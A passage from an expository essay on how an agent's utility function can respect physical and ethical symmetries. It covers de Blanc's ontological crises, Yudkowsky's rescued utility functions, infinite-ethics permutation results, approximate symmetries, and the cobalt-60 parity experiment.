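Ana and Ben now learn that they live in Galilean spacetime, where the probe has no absolute velocity, so −v² has no value. They could drop this term from their utility function, but if they have no other goals, they would then have no reason to prefer any setting of the engine. They could instead replace v with the probe's velocity relative to something else, such as the Earth, the universe's centre of mass or the microwave background. If the chosen standard has velocity w, the new utility is −(v − w)². A boost of everything leaves v − w unchanged, so all these replacements make Ana and Ben indifferent to such boosts.

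The standards move relative to one another. The microwave background looks about 3.4 thousandths of a degree warmer in the direction of our motion and cooler by the same amount in the opposite direction. From this, *Planck 2018 results. I. Overview and the cosmological legacy of Planck* (2018) gives the Sun's speed relative to the background as 369.82 km/s, with an uncertainty of 0.11 km/s. The Local Group, the cluster of galaxies that includes ours, moves faster, at about 620 km/s, because the Sun's orbit around our galaxy carries it roughly the opposite way.

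An infinite universe with matter spread evenly through it has no centre of mass, so the best substitute may be the average motion of distant matter. Astronomers can estimate our velocity relative to that matter by counting distant light sources, because our motion makes us see more of them ahead of us than behind. Lee, Oh and colleagues (2026), in *Dipole Anisotropy in Newly Sampled AGN Population*, counted about 637,000 active galactic nuclei, the bright centres of certain galaxies. They found an imbalance about 2.5 times what our speed of 370 km/s relative to the microwave background would produce. If our motion explains all of it, we are moving at about 925 km/s relative to distant matter, and distant matter is itself moving relative to the microwave background.

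Lee and colleagues mention other possible explanations: our part of the universe could be unusually uneven, or the surveys could contain errors. They also cite analyses that found no discrepancy. *Measuring cosmic bulk flow with kinetic Sunyaev-Zel'dovich velocity reconstruction* (2026) provides a separate check, using the way moving gas alters the microwave background to set upper limits on how fast distant matter moves relative to that background.

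Suppose for the sake of the example that we really are moving at 925 km/s relative to distant matter, in the same direction as relative to the microwave background. (Lee and colleagues found somewhat different directions.) If we also ignore the Earth's motion around the Sun, three settings of the engine give the probe these velocities in km/s:

| Change in the probe's velocity | Relative to the Earth | Relative to the microwave background | Relative to distant matter |
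|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 370 | 925 |
| −370 | −370 | 0 | 555 |
| −925 | −925 | −555 | 0 |

If only rest relative to the Earth matters, the best option is to do nothing and the worst is to slow the probe by 925 km/s. If only rest relative to distant matter matters, the order is reversed. If only rest relative to the microwave background matters, the best option is to change the probe's velocity by −370 km/s, followed by doing nothing. Dropping the term makes all three options equally good.

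Once Ana and Ben agree on a standard, they can measure the probe's velocity relative to it and no longer need an untestable guess. But they can't work out which standard to choose from measurements or from invariance under boosts. Invariance allows f to be any function of relative velocities, including one that is highest when the probe moves at 1,000 km/s relative to the Moon.

If they had wanted the probe to go as fast as possible in the positive direction, their choice of standard would not have mattered, because no change would come first, −370 second and −925 last in all three columns of the table.

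### Translating the old utility function

In *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (2011), Peter de Blanc looked for a systematic way to make such translations. The paper is about artificial agents whose programmers define a goal using one model of the world, which the agent later replaces with a better one. For instance, a programmer might define temperature by the movement of atoms, and the agent might adopt a quantum theory in which atoms are not basic objects.

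de Blanc uses a map φ that goes from the new model back to the old one. It gives each new state a probability distribution over old states, and the utility of the new state is the expected utility of that distribution. De Blanc wants φ to meet three requirements:

1. It depends on the structure of the models and not on how anyone labels their states.
2. If the two models have the same structure, φ matches them exactly.
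3. If they have nearly the same structure, φ matches them nearly exactly.

De Blanc considers models with finitely many states. Each action leads from one state to others with certain probabilities, and each state produces observations with certain probabilities. To test φ, we also need a map from old states to new ones, which de Blanc writes as φ⁻¹ although it need not be an exact inverse. We start with a new state, translate it into the old model, predict the result of an action there, translate the prediction back and compare it with what the new model predicts directly. We do the same starting from the old model, and also compare the observations that the models predict. We measure each mismatch by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two probability distributions are identical and grows as one becomes a worse approximation to the other. The best φ and φ⁻¹ minimize the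 total.

De Blanc tried this on an agent that believes it is in a corridor with four locations. It can move left or right, it can see whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither, and it wants to be at the right end. It then discovers that there are five locations. A program searched for the best maps by starting at random and making gradual improvements. It found several solutions that small changes could not improve, and the best from ten runs gave this φ, where the small remainders are due to rounding:

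| New location | Corresponding old location |
|---|---|
| 1 (left end) | 1 |
| 2 | 2 |
| 3 | 2 with probability 0.503, 3 with probability 0.496 |
| 4 | 3 |
| 5 (right end) | 4 (right end) |

In the new model, the right end has a utility of 1 and every other location has 0, which de Blanc thought intuitively correct. This is an easy case, because the agent can see when it is at the right end. If its goal had been the third location from the left, the new utilities of locations 3 and 4 would have been 0.496 and 1. The agent would then have gone to the fourth location, although someone could reasonably say that it should still go to the third.

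Translating utilities this way can also preserve distinctions that exist only because the old model was crude. Suppose the agent wanted to be as far right as possible, so its utility was the number of its location, and each of the four locations turns out to consist of ten smaller ones. If φ sends each small location to the large one that contains it, moving from the 11th to the 20th adds no utility, while the next step adds a whole unit. A utility that increased steadily would fit the original goal better. Since φ can assign probabilities, it could smooth out the jumps by changing those probabilities gradually from one small location to the next, but the agent then needs a reason to prefer the smoother map.

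For absolute rest, the difficulty is that the old model contains differences that the new one lacks. Here is a small example to which de Blanc's criterion applies. An agent believes in a hidden switch, which it wants to be on. It can press a button that flips the switch, or wait, but nothing it observes depends on the switch. It then learns that there is no switch, so the new model has a single state. Let φ match this state to "on" with probability p and to "off" otherwise. The total mismatch is

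−2 ln p − 2 ln(1 − p),

which is about 4.82 for p = 0.9 and reaches its minimum of about 2.77 at p = ½. The only state in the new model therefore has a utility of ½, whether or not the agent presses the button. In effect, the criterion drops the preference.

The same solution doesn't work for boosts, because there is no uniform probability distribution over all velocities. De Blanc's method is defined only for finite models, but suppose we extended it and found a map φ that translates our situation into a Newtonian one in which the Sun is at rest. Boosting everything φ produces by 370 km/s gives another map that fits the laws and the observations equally well. The first map leads to Ana's choice and the second to Ben's. A criterion that depends only on the structure of the two models has to score these maps equally, so it can't choose between them.

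De Blanc calls the method ad hoc and says it isn't computationally practical for large models. The paper was meant to start discussion of such cases, and it leaves open how people reinterpret their own values when their picture of the world changes.

### Rescue the preference or let it lapse?

In Arbital's *Rescuing the utility function*, Eliezer Yudkowsky proposes a default rule that if X turns out to consist of Y, we should feel about Y as we felt about X. Suppose people want the world to be warm for its own sake, then discover that heat is the disordered motion of particles. Under Yudkowsky's rule, a warm summer is still better than a cold winter. Some of these people instead conclude that heat doesn't exist and that there was never anything to value. Yudkowsky replies that they have moved from a fact about what heat is made of to a claim about what is worth caring about. Their inference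 is similar to concluding that Ana's preference lapses when she learns that there is no absolute rest, because there is nothing left for her to want.

Yudkowsky doesn't claim that consistency requires this. Someone who stops caring about warmth and someone who cares about the motion of particles both have consistent preferences and no wish to change them. His argument is for people who are still confused and have to decide which of these to become. He appeals to their sense that it would be foolish to discard everything they value because their first picture of the world was inaccurate.

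Heat is an easy case, however, because the motion of particles does everything that people thought heat did, such as melting ice and spreading from hot things to cold ones. A utility function that valued heat should therefore clearly value that motion. Absolute rest is harder because, in Newton's theory, it never had any effect on how bodies move relative to one another. We can't find a replacement for it by looking for something with the same effects, and nobody has discovered that absolute rest consists of rest relative to the microwave background.

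A closer comparison is Yudkowsky's example of people who believed that heat was a fluid called caloric and decided that caloric made warmth good. When they learn that caloric doesn't exist, they can stop caring about warmth, or transfer their feelings to whatever most resembles caloric, perhaps electricity. They can also return to how they felt about warmth before they had the theory, and apply those feelings to the world as it is. Yudkowsky thinks all three are consistent but finds the last the most appealing when a theory of value rests on a factual mistake.

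Going back to their earlier feelings might lead Ana and Ben to different answers. Perhaps Ana originally wanted the probe to stay where her grandchildren could find it, and decided after reading Newton that this meant absolute rest. Rest relative to the Sun or the Earth would then give her what she wanted. Ben may have wanted the probe's instruments to measure the same sky temperature in every direction, which requires rest relative to the microwave background. An artificial agent whose programmers gave it the utility −v² has no earlier feelings, but the programmers presumably had a reason for choosing that goal, and that reason could guide the translation.

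If there was never any further reason for the preference, the case for dropping it is stronger. A concern for rest relative to the microwave background would be a new preference, and there is no more reason to replace the old one with it than with a concern for rest relative to the Earth. Yudkowsky's warning against ending up with a utility of zero for everything applies only if absolute rest was all the agent valued. If Ana also cares about fuel or about what the probe discovers, she can drop the term for absolute rest and still have reasons to choose one course over another.

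## What is lost when the group is too large?

Ana's preference for absolute rest depended on distinctions that play no role in Newton's laws. A utility function that is invariant under too large a group has the opposite fault, because it assigns the same utility to states that differ in ways an agent may have good reason to care about. An invariant utility function is constant on each orbit, so when a larger group merges orbits, fewer pairs of states can differ in utility.

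In the limiting case, the group connects every history to every other, so there is only one orbit and every invariant utility function is constant. If its value is 3, every action has an expected utility of 3, whatever the probabilities, and the agent has no reason to prefer any of them. The classical symmetries of the oscillator have this effect, since they connect a body resting at the centre to one swinging widely.

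Earman considers two ways to defend the symmetry-to-reality inference against a theory like this. Defenders could accept that if the theory were true and complete, only one physical situation would be possible, however varied the solutions look. Earman thinks this position is unstable, because any sign that two solutions differ physically would refute it. Defenders could also dismiss such theories as toys that tell us little about the laws of a complicated world. Earman replies that toy systems are still a useful test of the inference.

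### Orbits that come close to everything

A group can have this effect even if it has infinitely many orbits. Suppose an agent cares only about the direction in which a pointer ends up, and the group consists of repeated turns through √2 revolutions, forwards or backwards. One turn moves the pointer on by a full revolution and about 149.12°. No number of turns brings it back exactly to its starting direction, because no multiple of √2 (other than zero) is a whole number. But it comes closer and closer:

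| Number of turns | Distance from the starting direction |
|---|---|
| 5 | 25.6° past it |
| 12 | 10.6° short of it |
| 29 | 4.4° past it |
| 70 | 1.8° short of it |

The orbit is also dense, meaning that the pointer comes arbitrarily close to every direction. If we divide the circle into N equal arcs, two of the pointer's first N + 1 directions, counting the starting one, must lie in the same arc. The turns that lead from one to the other therefore move the pointer by less than the width of an arc, but not by zero. Repeating this small move takes the pointer all the way round without skipping an arc. This works for any N, so the arcs can be as narrow as we like.

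Suppose the agent's utility function U is invariant under these turns and continuous, so that it has no sudden jumps. For any directions x and y, the orbit of x contains directions x₁, x₂, x₃, … that approach y. Each of them has utility U(x) by invariance, so U(y) = U(x) by continuity, and since this holds for every x and y, U is constant.

A utility function that jumps can avoid this conclusion, for example by assigning 1 to the directions on the orbit of due north and 0 to all others. But every range of directions, however narrow, contains both directions with utility 1 and directions with utility 0, so the agent could not tell whether it had succeeded from any measurement with a margin of error. If the agent's probabilities are spread smoothly over some range, the chance of landing on this orbit is zero, so all its options have an expected utility of 0.

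Much less is lost if the turn is exactly 149°. The pointer returns to its starting direction after 360 turns, so each orbit consists of 360 directions spaced 1° apart. A continuous utility function can still vary within each degree, for instance by favouring directions close to a whole number of degrees.

### A space station with and without weight

With larger groups in mechanics, the loss is usually partial. Consider a space station in the shape of a wheel, with a radius r of 100 m, that turns once every 20 seconds. Its rate of rotation ω is 0.314 radians per second, so the floor at the rim accelerates towards the centre at

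ω²r = 0.314² × 100 ≈ 9.9 m/s².

This is close to the acceleration of free fall on Earth, so the crew feel roughly their normal weight. The floor pushes on a 70 kg crew member with a force of about 690 newtons. On an identical station that doesn't turn, the floor exerts no force on the crew, and they are weightless.

Suppose both stations are perfectly rigid and everyone on board stays still relative to the floor. The distances on board are then the same in both histories at every moment. If we describe only the positions of things on the station, a time-dependent rotation of 18° per second turns one description into the other. A utility function that is invariant under such rotations must give both the same value, even if the crew's health depends on having weight.

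The loss is limited to histories in which nothing on board moves freely. If a crew member lets go of a ball 1 m above the floor of the turning station, it hits the floor in just under half a second, but on the station that isn't turning, the ball stays where it is. The distance between the ball and the floor then differs between the two histories, so no rotation turns one into the other.

A relationalist, who thinks that motion is only change in the relations between bodies, can also use the station's rotation relative to the stars. This is an invariant, because a transformation that turns the whole universe turns the stars along with the station. A utility function could therefore favour a station that turns once every 20 seconds relative to the stars. In our universe, this rotation is a good guide to whether the crew has weight, because frames that don't turn relative to distant matter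 are very nearly the ones in which Newton's laws hold. But it fails for a station alone in the universe, which by Newton's laws could still turn and give its crew weight. In Barbour and Bertotti's mechanics it could not, so nothing would be lost. Whether the group is too large therefore depends on which laws hold.

Another reply is that no station is perfectly rigid. A thin steel ring this size, supporting only itself, would grow by about 4 mm in radius when turning at this rate. The crew's spines would also be slightly compressed. Both effects are differences in distance, and time-dependent rotations preserve distances.

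This reply isn't enough by itself. An engineer could build the non-rotating station with a radius 4 mm longer and choose a slightly shorter crew, so that the distances match again. To tell the two stations apart, we would then have to know that the metal in one of them is under tension. A relationalist could include forces in the description, which would make the floor's push of 690 newtons an invariant that utility can depend on. That would restore what matters to the crew. But to predict the floor's push aboard a lone station, an agent would still need to know the station's angular momentum, as with Newton's globes.

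### Histories run backwards

Reversing time puts the events of a history in the opposite order and reverses every velocity. It leaves accelerations unchanged, so if gravity and springs are the only forces, a reversed history also obeys Newton's laws.

Earman uses time reversal to challenge the symmetry-to-reality inference. If all the fundamental laws are symmetric under time reversal, and symmetry-related histories are the same history, then the Second World War still came between the First World War and the Korean War, because reversal preserves betweenness. But it is not true that the three wars happened in that order rather than the reverse.

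A similar problem arises for preferences. Suppose a society's welfare in three successive centuries is 2, 5 and 9. In the reversed history it is 9, 5 and 2. The total is 16 both times, so a utility function equal to the total is invariant. If the agent also values improvement, measured by the last figure minus the first, this term is 7 for the original history and −7 for the reversed one, so an invariant utility function cannot include it. Requiring only that time reversal preserve the order of preferences doesn't help. If the agent preferred one history to its reverse, then reversing both would imply that it also preferred the reverse to the original, so it must be indifferent between them. A similar argument applies to any transformation of finite order.

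Earman suggests three replies for defenders of the inference. They can accept that events have no earlier-to-later order. They can say that we perceive events as ordered in time although they are not. Or they can explain the order of events in a way that doesn't depend on the inference.

An explanation of this last kind could preserve most of the preference for improvement. Suppose "earlier" means the direction people remember. Someone living through the Korean War remembers the Second World War in both histories, so by this standard the wars happen in the same order in both. Welfare also rises in both. An invariant utility function can therefore favour improvement in the direction away from what people remember.

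On this account, the agent can still prefer a society that flourishes to one that declines in the ordinary way. People in the declining society also grow older and remember their youth, so its history is not the reverse of the flourishing one. The agent only has to be indifferent between the flourishing history and its exact reverse, in which smoke and ash turn into wood and the dead come back to life. The account does not cover histories without memories, or histories in which memories point in different directions at different times. It also doesn't satisfy an agent who thinks time itself has a direction and wants welfare to rise along it.

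The problem remains even though the weak interaction violates time-reversal symmetry. Physicists think that the laws are symmetric if we reverse time, reflect everything in a mirror and exchange matter with antimatter, and this combined transformation also reverses the order of the wars. Finally, an agent can reject the inference, as Earman does for symmetries of this kind, and count the history and its reverse as two histories. The symmetry of the laws is then no reason to value them equally.

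### Shifting an infinite population

In infinite ethics, which compares worlds that contain infinitely many people, mathematicians have worked out exactly how large a group can be. Imagine one person at each integer. Everyone from 0 upwards has a welfare of 1, and everyone below 0 has a welfare of 0. Now shift the whole pattern one place to the left:

| Person | … | −3 | −2 | −1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | … |
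|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original pattern | … | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | … |
| Shifted pattern | … | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | … |

The shift is a permutation, a rearrangement of the same welfare levels among the same people. Each person gets the level their neighbour on the right had before. An impartial agent might think it doesn't matter who has which level, and so be indifferent to every permutation. But the shift makes person −1 better off and nobody worse off, so the strong Pareto principle implies that it is an improvement. No ranking of worlds can satisfy both this principle and indifference to every permutation.

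Impartiality requires indifference here, but the two descriptions are not redundant. The rows of the table describe different worlds, because person −1 lives well in one and badly in the other. If people had no identity apart from their place in the pattern, the rows would describe the same world, nobody would have gained from the shift, and the Pareto principle would not apply.

### Which permutations are compatible with the Pareto principle?

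Basu and Mitra, in *On the Existence of Paretian Social Welfare Relations for Infinite Utility Streams*, determined which permutations an agent can be indifferent to without violating the Pareto principle. Their theorem depends on the idea of a cyclic permutation, which returns each person to their starting place after some finite number of repetitions. Swapping neighbours is cyclic, but the shift is not. Demichelis, Mitra and Sorger (2010), in *Intergenerational equity and stationarity*, state the theorem in two parts, for rankings that are transitive but may leave some pairs of worlds unranked:

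1. If a ranking satisfies the Pareto principle, the permutations to which it is always indifferent are all cyclic, and they form a group.
2. For every group of cyclic permutations, there is a ranking that satisfies the Pareto principle and is always indifferent to exactly those permutations.

*Ordering infinite utility streams* (Lauwers 2009) gives a short proof that the permutations must be cyclic. If a permutation isn't cyclic, it moves some person through an endless series of places without ever returning. Together with the places that lead to this person, these form a line like the integers, and the permutation shifts everyone along it. If everyone on one half of the line has a welfare of 1 and everyone on the other half has 0, the same conflict arises. A cyclic permutation instead divides people into separate finite loops and doesn't change the total welfare on any loop, so nobody can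 gain unless someone on the same loop loses.

We can't avoid the conflict by weakening the Pareto principle to cover only changes that benefit everyone. Lauwers gives the people on the line the welfare levels

…, 1/5, 1/3, 1, 3/2, 7/4, 11/6, …

Since welfare rises all along the line, a shift of one place to the left makes every person on it better off.

The permutations must form a group because indifference is transitive. If x is as good as y and y is as good as z, then x is as good as z, so an agent that is indifferent to two permutations must be indifferent to their combination. Demichelis and colleagues show how restrictive this is with an example in which generations are numbered from 1. One permutation swaps 1 with 2, 3 with 4 and so on, and another swaps 2 with 3, 4 with 5 and so on. Both are cyclic, but applying the second and then the first moves 1 to 2, 2 to 4, 4 to 6 and so on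 without end. An agent that accepts the Pareto principle can therefore be indifferent to either permutation, but not both. Adachi, Cato and Kamaga (2010) showed that an agent can be indifferent to all cyclic permutations at once if only strict preference has to be transitive.

Suitable groups can still be large. For example, we can divide the generations into blocks of equal length and allow any rearrangement within each block. Rearranging within blocks of two makes the sequence 1, 0, 1, 0, … as good as 0, 1, 0, 1, …. Rearranging within blocks of two and then within blocks of three never moves anyone out of their block of six, so these permutations, taken for all block lengths, form a group. Demichelis and colleagues constructed larger groups that contain this one. But no suitable group contains all the others, because the two ways of swapping neighbours can't belong to the same suitable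 group. Some groups are maximal, meaning that adding any further permutation would violate the Pareto principle, but Lauwers proved that nobody can explicitly construct one.

### Preserving the order of preferences instead

An agent could respect every permutation in a weaker sense, called order preservation, if permuting two worlds in the same way never changed how it ranked them. Goodman and Lederman (2024), in *Maximal Social Welfare Relations on Infinite Populations Satisfying Permutation Invariance*, argue that this requirement expresses impartiality better than indifference does. Suppose an agent prefers one world to another only if someone is better off in it and nobody is worse off. The agent doesn't favour anyone in particular, yet it is not indifferent to the shift. Its preferences keep the same order under every permutation, so order preservation is compatible with the Pareto principle.

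But the two are not compatible with a complete ranking, one that compares every pair of worlds. Askell (2018), in *Pareto Principles in Infinite Ethics*, had already argued for this result. Goodman and Lederman's proof uses three worlds, which look like this if we place people at the integers:

| Person | … | −2 | −1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | … |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| World A | … | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | … |
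| World B | … | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | … |
| World C | … | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | … |

Exchanging each person n with person −1 − n turns A into B and B into A. If the agent preferred A to B, it would also have to prefer B to A, and vice versa. So if it compares them at all, it must be indifferent. Exchanging n with −n does the same for B and C. An agent that compares both pairs must then be indifferent between A and C, but the Pareto principle requires it to prefer A, because person 0 is better off in A and everyone else is equally well off in both. So a ranking that satisfies the Pareto principle and order preservation has to leave some pairs of worlds unranked.

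A utility function gives every world a number, so it compares every pair. No utility function over these worlds can satisfy the Pareto principle and respect all permutations, even in the weaker sense. Goodman and Lederman think the assumption to give up may be completeness, which says that every pair of worlds can be compared. In *Pareto for the People* (2025), they use a related argument to conclude that for some pairs of possible situations, neither is at least as good as the other.

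They also worked out how many comparisons an agent can keep. Let w(x) and v(x) be person x's welfare in worlds w and v. Their rule counts w as at least as good as v if and only if

Σ (w(x) − v(x))

is zero or more, or positive infinity, whatever the order in which we add the terms. By this rule, A is better than C because the sum is 1. A and B are not comparable, because infinitely many people do better in each. If each world contains only finitely many different welfare levels, any ranking that meets three conditions makes no comparisons beyond those of this rule. Two of the conditions are the Pareto principle and order preservation. The third, Quasi-Independence, is that averaging two worlds person by person with the same third world, in the same proportions, never overturns a judgement that one is at least as good as the other.

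Quasi-Independence rules out valuing equality for its own sake. Suppose two worlds are equally good and differ only in which of two people has a welfare of 1 and which has 0. Averaging each world with the first shows that a world in which both people have ½ is exactly as good as the first. The result also fails if a world can contain infinitely many different welfare levels. Goodman and Lederman found a ranking for such worlds that meets all three conditions and makes more comparisons, and they leave open whether any ranking makes the most comparisons.

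An agent who respects all permutations loses some plausible rankings, even when welfare is only 0 or 1. Suppose that people are numbered from 1, and that every second person has a welfare of 1 in one world while every third person does in another. Infinitely many people do better in each world than in the other, and a permutation can exchange these two groups, so the agent can't rank the worlds, even though we might expect the first to be better. Economists' usual method of adding up welfare from the first generation onwards does favour the first world, because it depends on the order of the numbering, which an arbitrary permutation would destroy.

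### What a utility function can keep

An agent that wants a utility function can weaken the Pareto principle. In *A Social Welfare Function Satisfying Anonymity and Almost Weak Pareto*, Dubey and Laguzzi (2026) require only that a change is an improvement if nobody loses and all but finitely many people gain. For welfare levels of 1, 2, 3 and so on, they constructed a utility function that meets this condition and is invariant under every permutation. It ranks outcomes first by how many people are at the lowest level, with fewer being better. If two outcomes have the same finite number there, it ranks them by how many people are at the next level, and so on. But once infinitely many people are at some level, people above that level don't affect the ranking.

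The same method works for welfare levels of 0 and 1. It gives the same utility to the original pattern on the integers, the shifted pattern and a world where everyone has welfare 0. Infinitely many people can therefore go from 0 to 1 without any increase in utility. Dubey and Laguzzi also proved that no such function exists if the possible welfare levels include a set ordered like the integers, as the numbers between 0 and 1 do.

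Alternatively, an agent can keep the strong Pareto principle and be indifferent only to permutations that move finitely many people. Complete rankings of this kind exist but, as Goodman and Lederman recount, nobody can explicitly describe one, and if there are enough welfare levels, no utility function can represent one. The existence proofs rely on the axiom of choice, which allows infinitely many choices without a rule for making them. *There can be equitable social welfare orders but no fair voting system* (Fatalini and Serafin, 2026) shows that these rankings need less of this axiom than a fair voting system for infinitely many voters does, but it doesn't provide a ranking that anyone could use.

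A more radical response is to give up impartiality. *Infinite ethics and the limits of impartiality* (2026) argues that a rational agent who wants only what is best for each of infinitely many people must care about some of them more than others. On that view, which permutations a utility function should respect depends partly on whose it is.

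## What if a symmetry holds only approximately?

The groups so far exactly preserve the laws, or whatever an agent cares about. Many symmetries in nature are only approximate, including boosts of a ship that isn't quite isolated. An agent might still want to ignore the resulting small differences, but it can lose more by ignoring them than their size suggests.

### How similar is similar enough?

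*An Invitation to Approximate Symmetry, with Three Applications to Intertheoretic Relations* (Fletcher 2019) defines approximate symmetry using a similarity relation on the possible states of a system. Every state must be similar to itself, and if x is similar to y, then y must be similar to x. A transformation T is an approximate symmetry if T(x) is similar to x for every state x.

This makes approximate symmetry relative to a standard of similarity. One of Fletcher's examples is a helical gear, whose teeth slant the opposite way from those of its mirror image. Suppose the two shapes differ by 0.1 mm where they differ most. Reflection is then an approximate symmetry of the gear if we tolerate differences of 0.2 mm, but not if we tolerate only 0.05 mm. Fletcher thinks the standard should depend on matters such as what we can measure, not on taste, but doubts that such matters always single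 out one numerical measure of distance.

Approximate symmetries may not form a group, because similarity need not be transitive. Suppose we count two whole numbers as similar if they differ by at most 1. Then 0 is similar to 1, and 1 to 2, but 0 is not similar to 2. So adding 1 is an approximate symmetry, but adding 1 twice is not. Quotienting by approximate symmetries can therefore merge states that are not similar. If we treat 0 and 1 as the same state, and also 1 and 2, we have to treat 0 and 2 as the same, and eventually all the whole numbers.

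We could avoid this by merging only some of the similar states, but there may be several ways to do it. If each compass direction is similar to its two neighbours, we can merge north with east and south with west, or east with south and west with north. The similarity relation gives no reason to prefer one over the other.

### Two bounds on the loss

For an agent, a natural standard is to count two histories as similar if their utilities differ by at most some small amount e. Suppose that no member of a group G changes the utility of any history by more than this:

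|U(gx) − U(x)| ≤ e for every history x and every g in G.

There is then an invariant utility function V that is always within e/2 of U. For any two histories on the same orbit, some member of G turns one into the other, so their utilities differ by at most e. The utilities on each orbit therefore lie in a range no wider than e. Let V assign the midpoint of that range to every history on the orbit. V is then constant on each orbit, and no history's utility is more than e/2 from the midpoint.

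Choosing by V costs at most e. Since V is within e/2 of U for every outcome, the expected values of U and V for any action, EU and EV, also differ by at most e/2. If the agent chooses action a because no alternative has a higher expected V, then for any alternative b,

EU(b) ≤ EV(b) + e/2 ≤ EV(a) + e/2 ≤ EU(a) + e.

The loss can be as large as e. Suppose e is 0.01 and two actions lead to histories on the same orbit, one worth 5.00 and the other 5.01. V assigns both histories 5.005, so the agent may choose the worse action and lose 0.01.

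This bound requires every member of the group to make little difference, but often we know only that small steps do. Suppose an agent's utility is 0.01 for each metre per second of a probe's absolute velocity. A boost g of 1 m/s changes the utility by e = 0.01, which may seem negligible. For n boosts in a row, the total change is no greater than the sum of the separate changes:

|U(gⁿx) − U(x)| ≤ |U(gx) − U(x)| + … + |U(gⁿx) − U(gⁿ⁻¹x)| ≤ ne.

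With n = 1,000, this limit is 10, and the probe reaches it because every boost changes the utility in the same direction. If we treat a boost of 1 m/s as redundant, we have to treat a boost of 1,000 m/s as redundant too. An optimiser that treats the orbit as one state therefore ignores the difference of 10, and larger differences further along the orbit.

For example, suppose someone offers the agent a payment worth 0.002 for each 1 m/s reduction in its velocity. An agent that ignores absolute velocity accepts 1,000 times and counts a gain of 2. It has also lost 10 by its original utility function, so it is 8 worse off. If the boosts had gone forwards or backwards at random, most of the changes in utility would have cancelled, typically leaving a difference of about 0.3. But an optimiser accepts every offer that looks profitable, and here all of those offers reduce its velocity.

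Small differences can't add up to much on a short orbit. If each step is a turn of one degree, no direction on the orbit is more than 180 steps from any other, so steps that each change the value by at most 0.01 can't change it by more than 1.8 in total. There is no such limit for an agent that keeps revising its model of the world. De Blanc's requirement that nearly isomorphic models be mapped nearly isomorphically limits the change at each revision, but not the total over many revisions.

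### From Galilean to Lorentz boosts

Physicists long took Galilean boosts to be exact symmetries of nature. Special relativity, which Albert Einstein published in 1905, replaced them with Lorentz boosts. For a boost by u along the x-axis, the formulas are:

| | Galilean boost | Lorentz boost |
|---|---|---|
| Position | x′ = x + ut | x′ = γ(x + ut) |
| Time | t′ = t | t′ = γ(t + ux/c²) |

Here c is the speed of light and γ = 1/√(1 − u²/c²). At 30 km/s, roughly the Earth's speed around the Sun, γ exceeds 1 by only five parts in a billion. The more important difference is the term ux/c², which grows with distance. At this speed, it increases from a third of a microsecond for events 1,000 km apart to about 53 minutes for events one light-year apart. Fletcher therefore treats slow Lorentz boosts as approximating Galilean ones only within a limited region of spacetime.

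Neither the Galilean group nor the Lorentz group contains the other. A Galilean boost keeps simultaneous events simultaneous, while a Lorentz boost doesn't if the events are separated along the direction of the boost. A Lorentz boost also preserves the speed of light, which a Galilean boost changes. So an agent that has respected the Galilean group must both remove some transformations from the group and add others to correct its utility function.

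Suppose an agent wants two ceremonies to be simultaneous, one on Earth and one on a space station a light-year away. Its utility is minus the number of minutes between them, a quantity that is invariant under Galilean boosts. If the ceremonies are simultaneous for an observer at rest relative to the Earth, the utility is 0. For an observer moving at 30 km/s along the line from the Earth to the station, the ceremonies are 53 minutes apart, so the utility is −53. According to special relativity, neither observer is mistaken.

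As with Ana's wish for absolute rest, the agent could pick a standard, such as simultaneity for an observer at rest relative to the Earth. Or it could care only about whether a light signal from one ceremony could reach the other in time, which all observers agree on. But light takes a year to travel between the ceremonies, so the agent would then be indifferent between perfect timing and a gap of eleven months by Earth clocks.

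Galilean invariance can also prevent a utility function from depending on how much a traveller ages, which an agent might care about. If a traveller moves at 80% of the speed of light for ten years by Earth clocks, special relativity implies that the traveller ages only six years. This six-year figure equals √(t² − x²/c²), where t is the duration of the journey and x its length, and Lorentz boosts leave it unchanged. Galilean boosts change x but not t. A Galilean-invariant utility function that depends only on where and when the journey starts and ends can therefore depend on the ten years, but not on the six.

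Fletcher argues that a better theory can have more symmetry than the one it replaces, contrary to a precise version of a restricted principle that the philosopher Michael Redhead defended in 1975. If better theories never had more symmetry, agents would only ever have to split orbits. Fletcher's example again uses gears, which an old theory describes as slanting slightly to the left and a new one describes as straight. The shapes are similar enough for the new theory to explain why the old one worked. Reflection leaves the straight gears unchanged, but it turns left-slanting gears into right-slanting ones, which may be too different from the originals to count as similar.

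### The cobalt-60 experiment

Mirror symmetry also turned out to be inexact. According to NIST's *The Reversal of Parity Law in Nuclear Physics*, physicists had accepted since 1925 that any physical system and its mirror image behave the same way, a principle called the conservation of parity. In 1956, T. D. Lee and C. N. Yang surveyed the evidence and found none for or against the principle in weak interactions, which include the beta decay of atomic nuclei. One test they proposed was to check whether spinning nuclei emit electrons equally in both directions along their axis.

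If mirror symmetry and rotational symmetry both hold, a spinning nucleus must emit electrons equally up and down. Suppose instead that a nucleus spins anticlockwise, seen from above, and emits more electrons downwards than upwards. In an upright mirror, the nucleus spins clockwise and still emits more electrons downwards. But if we turn the original nucleus upside down, it spins clockwise seen from above and emits more electrons upwards. The two symmetries would then require a clockwise nucleus to behave in both ways, which is impossible.

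Wu, Ambler and colleagues (1957), in *Experimental Test of Parity Conservation in Beta Decay*, tested this with radioactive cobalt-60. The nuclei's spins normally point in all directions, so any asymmetry would average out. The team grew a thin layer of crystal containing cobalt-60 on top of another crystal and cooled it to about 0.003 degrees above absolute zero, so that a magnetic field could line up most of the spins. A detector about 2 cm above the cobalt counted electrons, while other detectors used gamma rays to measure how well the spins were aligned. Reversing the field let the team compare electron emission along the spins with emission against them.

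More electrons came out in the direction opposite to the spin. The count was high with the field in one direction and low with it in the other, and both counts approached the same value as the crystal warmed over about six minutes. The asymmetry disappeared at the same time as the alignment. Wu and colleagues also used the same apparatus to test a drop of cobalt solution dried on a plastic disk, where the cobalt would not get cold enough to align. They found no large asymmetry, which counted against the idea that a distorted magnetic field had caused the effect.

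The effect was substantial. If the emission rate at an angle θ from the spin is proportional to 1 + α cos θ, mirror symmetry requires α = 0. The team estimated α at about −0.4, which makes the ratio of emission opposite to the spin to emission along it 1.4 to 0.6. Because the nuclei were only about 60% polarised, the team calculated that full alignment would give an α of about −0.7 or more negative, which is a ratio of at least about 1.7 to 0.3.

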